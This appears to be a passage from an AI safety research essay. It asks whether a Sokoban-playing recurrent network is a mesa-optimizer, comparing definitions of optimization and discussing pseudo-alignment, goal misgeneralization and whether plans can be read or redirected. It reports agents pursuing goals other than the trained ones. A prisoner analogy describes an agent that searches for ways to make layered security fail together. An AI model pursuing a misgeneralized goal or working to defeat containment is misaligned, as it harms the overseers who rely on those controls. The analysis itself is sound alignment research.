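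Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. The timing in their five examples fits this. Both plans changed when the wall disappeared after the first step, one of two changed when it disappeared after the second, and the only plan tested after the third did not change. Five levels are too few to establish a pattern. The examples also show only the plan that probes read from the network, so they don't measure how often the agent solved such levels.

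Researchers could also track the network's value estimate. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a model-free agent on the survival game Crafter, then changed only one thing in a state and recorded how the estimated value changed. After long training, the estimates reflected what each achievement requires and what raises or lowers the player's health. The DRC also produces a value estimate at every step, so the corridor test could measure how many steps pass before the displaced box affects it. If the estimate changed before the planned push did, the network would have detected the problem before finding a solution.

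## Whether learned planning counts as mesa-optimization

The Sokoban DRC forms routes for its boxes, drops some of the routes and follows the rest. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer, so the DRC is one if it optimizes while it acts. Taufeeque and colleagues think it does. They used the term when they released their network in 2024, before they had worked out how it plans, and their 2026 conference slides present it as a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

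Whether learned planning counts as mesa-optimization depends partly on how the network works, which is only partly understood, and partly on the definition of "optimizer", which people have disputed since the term appeared.

### The argument for the label

Researchers knew of no mesa-optimizers when Hubinger and colleagues coined the term in 2019. Von Oswald and colleagues later argued in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023) that transformers can fit a linear regression to the data in their input while processing it. Regression has a clear objective, minimizing prediction error, but Taufeeque and colleagues call this "hardly agentic behavior". The DRC acts in an environment over dozens of moves, and they identify both the process that builds its plans and the activations that decide between them. They conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

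One set of slides defines a mesa-optimizer as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. This is looser than the definition in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), which also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly.

### The 2019 definition, clause by clause

The DRC's space of options is made up of routes for a box, since its memory can hold almost any such route as a chain of arrows. It doesn't search the much larger space of complete solutions, because it doesn't store them.

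When two routes are equally good, the network initially represents both and then suppresses one, so it selects between them. But this competition occurs at individual squares and involves only a few routes.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* treats search as a matter of degree, so that a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best. By that measure the DRC is much less search-like than MuZero, which runs 50 to 800 simulations per move. The DRC often plans a single route for a box and changes the route where it fails.

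Revising a single route can still be search. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, and gradient descent also works on one candidate at a time, improving it step by step. The comparison with the DRC holds only if something in the network determines what counts as an improvement.

In the DRC, the strength of the activations along a route acts as the objective. Walls weaken a route, and the strongest direction on a square wins, which favours routes that reach a target. But this strength measures only one box's route, and Taufeeque and colleagues identify no quantity that scores the plan for the whole level and then determines what the agent does.

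The network does output one number about the whole level, the critic's estimate of future reward, but the agent's action doesn't depend on it. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes this estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels, so it would come after the plan and play no part in choosing it.

Explicit representation is the hardest clause for the DRC to meet. MuZero's search stores the value of a line of play as a number in a known place. In the DRC, the strength on each square keeps changing with the strength on its neighbours, and each of the three layers has its own version. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a plan's value as "the result of an equilibrium rather than a variable assignment".

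These strengths don't represent everything the network seems to be aiming at. The agent usually takes short routes because they connect sooner, not because the path channels measure length. A textbook search would put the preference for short routes in its objective, but in the DRC it is a side effect of the order in which the network finds its options.

Whether the DRC meets this clause depends on what "explicitly" means. Hubinger goes by the role a quantity plays, and path strength plays the role of an objective. Matthew Barnett takes "explicit" to mean that the information is easy to extract, and a full statement of the DRC's objective would not be easy to extract from its weights.

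The DRC therefore meets the definition in a weak form. It searches for routes for individual boxes, considering few candidates and judging them by a learned criterion. Calling it a mesa-optimizer for box routes seems fair, but the evidence does not show that it searches for ways to achieve an overall goal of its own.

### What a sceptic can still say

A sceptic could point to the unlabelled channels and the changes of plan that nobody can explain. If unexplained signals often determine which route the agent chooses, then "it searches for the best route" describes only part of what happens.

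Neither Bush and colleagues nor Taufeeque and colleagues have isolated the network's goal and replaced it with another. Bush and colleagues made the agent take a different route to the same destination, which shows that the network uses its plan, but they did not change the goal. Eight of the channels respond mostly to targets, so a useful next experiment would be to plant a target signal in them on an ordinary floor square and see whether routes extend backward from it and the agent delivers a box there. Taufeeque and colleagues report intervention scores for the movement and next-action channels but not for the target channels.

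Even successfully planting a target would prove less than it seems to, because it is close to showing the network a different image. To replace the goal, a researcher would have to make the network do something else with the same image, such as keep boxes off the targets, without retraining it.

Finally, the evidence is narrow. Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered one network that plays Sokoban. They are fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) networks trained on the puzzle learn the same algorithm, but they note that other architectures and games could lead to quite different ones.

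### The same clauses for other agents

MuZero meets every clause, but its programmers wrote the search, so it is not a mesa-optimizer on the stricter usage.

The reactive network in the table below comes from Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019). It is a feedforward network that plays a game in which it earns reward by opening chests with keys. It has learned to follow the wall until it sees a key, then walk to the nearest one. It selects among options only in its last layer, where it takes the action with the highest score.

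| Agent | Options at run time | Comparison | Objective | Explicit? | Optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Routes for each box | A few routes, through competition on single squares | Strength of the route | Only on the loose reading | Weakly, and a mesa-optimizer to the same degree |
| MuZero | Sequences of actions | 50 to 800 simulations per move | Predicted reward and value | Yes | Yes, but not a mesa-optimizer on the stricter usage |
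| Dreamer policy | Single actions | None built in | None built in | No | No, unless the policy has learned to plan |
| Reactive network | Single actions | Takes the highest of a few scores | None beyond those scores | No | No |

If taking the highest of four scores counted as a search over four options, nearly every game-playing network would be an optimizer.

The Dreamer entry is the least certain because it is based only on how Hafner and colleagues designed the agent. Judging by design alone would have been wrong for the DRC, which also has no built-in search.

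### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski objects that the definition covers only selection, one of two things people mean by optimization. A selection process such as gradient descent can try any option with feedback on each, and only the final result has to be right. The other kind of optimization is control, as in a heat-seeking missile, which has a single flight in which every correction counts. A controller need not search or store its goal anywhere. Demski describes plants as very complicated thermostats, which achieve complicated things without any visible representation of a target.

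Every agent in the table is a controller, because each acts in a world where its earlier moves affect its later ones. MuZero is also a selector when it chooses a move, and the DRC is a selector on a small scale. Sokoban makes the boundary between selection and control unusually clear. Before the agent acts, the DRC can plan a route down a corridor and drop it within a few ticks if the route is blocked. Once the agent has pushed a box into the corridor, the mistake may be permanent.

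Demski judges selection by whether it finds options that score well in the agent's model, and control by whether things go well in the world. A search that relies on outdated values, as MuZero's did after a local change in reward, can therefore succeed as selection and fail as control.

A learned system can also control its environment well with hardly any selection. The networks that Ji-An and Mattar studied did this by tracking which state was currently the good one and responding with stored answers. Demski later called learned systems that search internally "mesa-searchers" and those that only control "mesa-controllers". Ji-An and Mattar's networks would be mesa-controllers, and so would Barnett's reactive network.

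*asot consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* rejects a neat division between agents that training has optimized and agents that optimize, because a system without explicit search can still steer the world towards states that satisfy a learned objective.

### Optimization by its effects

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) goes further and defines optimization without reference to the agent's internal workings. For Flint, an optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move from any of a wide range of starting points, called the basin, to a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still arrives at 1.414. Another example is a team of people building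 a house, who will rebuild a wall if someone knocks it down.

In Sokoban, the optimizing system would be the agent and the warehouse together. The target configurations are those with every box on a target. The basin contains the positions from which the agent can still finish, and a box stuck in the wrong corner takes the system out of the basin permanently. By this standard, a DRC, MuZero, and the ResNet that solves 96% of levels all belong to optimizing systems. So would a purely reactive network that played as well, which means the account doesn't distinguish agents that plan from equally capable agents that don't.

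Flint cites a feedforward network that identifies faces as an example of an AI that isn't an optimizing system. A feedforward network that plays Sokoban is different because it acts repeatedly on an environment that changes in response, so it has a chance to correct what has gone wrong.

The same idea can apply to the DRC's memory. When Taufeeque and colleagues put two unfinished routes there, the network settled on one or the other depending on where it started, and both routes worked. This looks like a ball in a valley with two low points, which Flint counts as an optimizing system with two target configurations. So the DRC's planning may be optimization in some sense even if nobody can write down its objective, although a single level is weak evidence for that.

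A drawback of the account's breadth is that a ball rolling into a valley also counts. Flint deals with this by grading systems, and retargetability is an especially useful grade here. A system is retargetable if a very small change would give it a different target. A robot that carries a vase to a location stored in its memory is retargetable, since changing a few numbers sends the vase elsewhere, while a ball in a valley is not.

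The DRC's routes are easy to change, but no one has shown that its goal is. MuZero is harder to retarget than one might expect of an agent that searches explicitly, because its objective is spread across the weights of the networks that predict rewards and values.

### Direct and amortized optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge distinguishes two kinds of optimizer by where the optimization takes place. A direct optimizer works out an answer for each new case, as tree search does. An amortized optimizer learns a function from many cases and applies it to new ones, reusing the effort it spent on learning. This distinction is close to the trade-off in Hubinger and colleagues' formula, which divides optimization between training and run time.

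MuZero uses both direct and amortized optimization. Its search is direct, and its policy prior amortizes the results of past searches. Dreamer's policy amortizes what it learned from imagined rollouts, and the reactive network amortizes what it learned from real play. The DRC mostly uses amortized optimization, with some direct optimization. The small gain from thinking steps suggests that the direct part is modest, but it understates that part because the network also plans during its ordinary ticks.

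This definition describes the four agents better than the others here because it allows an agent to be a mixture. It is less useful for determining what an agent's goal is.

### Can the goal differ from the trained one?

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective during training but not elsewhere. Its abilities may carry over to new situations where the two objectives disagree, so it could competently pursue the wrong one.

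*Risks from Learned Optimization* also defines a system's behavioural objective as the objective an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Every system has one, but it can be useless. A bottle cap's behavioural objective, for example, is to behave exactly like a bottle cap. An optimizer's behavioural objective should be more informative, because the optimizer selects all of its outputs by a single criterion.

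Taufeeque and colleagues report one difference between the DRC's objective and its training reward, which they call benign. The path channels don't account for the cost of each step. When the network kept the longer of two planted routes, the six extra pushes would reduce the reward by 0.6, while solving a four-box level earns 14 before step costs. The agent still delivers boxes to targets, so this is far from a divergent goal like the one in the red door example.

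Showing a divergent goal would require a DRC trained on levels where two goals coincide. Researchers could, for example, put a coloured mark on the floor that always lies on a target during training, then move it to a different square in the test. Before the agent made its first move, they could see in the path channels whether routes grew back from the targets or from the marks, which behaviour alone could not reveal. If the routes grew from the marks, the agent would be skilfully delivering boxes to the wrong squares, using a planner that people largely understand.

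An agent's goal can also differ from the training objective without any search. Barnett's network heads for keys because keys usually led to reward. In a level with many keys and few chests, it might collect keys it has no use for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues found a similar result, which also doesn't require search, in *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022). They trained model-free agents on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end.

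Barnett therefore prefers to talk about malign generalization, in which a system does something so bad in deployment that its designers would rather it had failed completely. He also points out that people, whom Hubinger and colleagues use as an example of mesa-optimizers, make most of their decisions without explicit optimization.

In the discussion under his post, one commenter distinguished three levels of the worry. The most general is that the system generalizes badly in any way. The middle one is that the system can sensibly be described as pursuing a goal, and the goal is wrong. The most specific is that the system contains an explicit search, world model and utility function. The commenter worried that readers of the 2019 paper would think only about the most specific level. One of its coauthors largely agreed, and was willing to give up the claim that agents are best described as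 optimizers, but not the claim that an agent's goals can differ from what training rewarded.

This seems right to me as far as goals go, but search still matters for how much harm a wrong goal can do.

 

Another commenter illustrated the point with three prisoners. Alice spends every waking moment planning an escape. Carol never thinks about escaping, though she would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day but works on an escape plan for the other hour, so a prison architect has to treat him like Alice. If the prison has five layers of security that each work 90% of the time, Carol has a one in 100,000 chance of finding all five open by luck, but Bob will look for a way to make them fail together.

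The example weakens the objection that heuristics produce much of the DRC's behavior. An agent that usually relies on habit and searches only on hard levels is still a searcher on the levels where search matters most.

### Can anyone read or redirect the plan?

An agent that plans could be easier to predict than one that doesn't, because an observer may be able to read its plans. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested this on agents that plan explicitly, agents that seem to plan implicitly, such as the DRC, and agents that do not plan. It compared two ways of predicting each agent's behaviour. One used the agent's internals, meaning the plans of the explicit planners and the activations of the others. The other ran the agent inside a learned model of the environment.

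The explicit planners' plans were significantly more informative than the other agents' activations. Predicting actions from the plans was also more robust than simulation when the learned model was poor. The results for predicting events were more mixed.

A programmed search therefore makes an agent easier to predict, at least with these methods. The gap may narrow as researchers learn which activations encode an agent's plans. Taufeeque and colleagues' path channels predict box movements many steps ahead, and a predictor that used only those channels would start with an advantage over one that had to find them among all the activations.

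Redirecting an agent is different from reading its plans. Bush and colleagues could change the DRC's routes by adding a few vectors to its memory, although nobody had designed it to accept such changes. Both reading and redirecting depend on whether the network stores its plan in a form that people can find, not on whether it counts as a mesa-optimizer. A network that searched more thoroughly might store its plans in a form that is harder to read.

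### What a missing search module can assure

An engineer who leaves out a search module knows that the program around the network won't search, and also knows how depth and memory limit any planning inside the network.

Within those limits, the architecture guarantees very little about what a network learns. The DRC has no search module, but it learned to form and compare routes. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that networks trained on mazes or chess would not solve them by repeatedly applying the same procedure, because a feedforward network would waste space storing a separate copy of it in each layer. The essay made an exception for architectures with more recurrence, which covers the DRC because it applies the same kernels at every tick. The chess results, which varied with the pattern of squares, fit the prediction better than the DRC does.

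If learned optimization grows gradually, as the essay expects, a rule that treats networks as safe until someone finds a search module inside them would always treat them as safe.

One argument that training will produce search is that a search program is short compared with a long list of heuristics. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* offers some reassurance, arguing that this reasoning is much weaker for networks that use a fixed amount of computation and whose training does not strongly favour short programs, which describes most modern deep learning. The DRC's search uses few candidates and many heuristics, roughly as one would expect if training favours search only weakly, though even that weak pressure was enough to produce some search.

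Testing the trained network is more informative than examining its design. An engineer can give a recurrent network extra thinking steps to see whether it plays better, or erase its memory to see how much worse it plays, as researchers have done with the DRC. Neither test would detect a search that starts and finishes within a single move, and neither shows what the agent is searching for.
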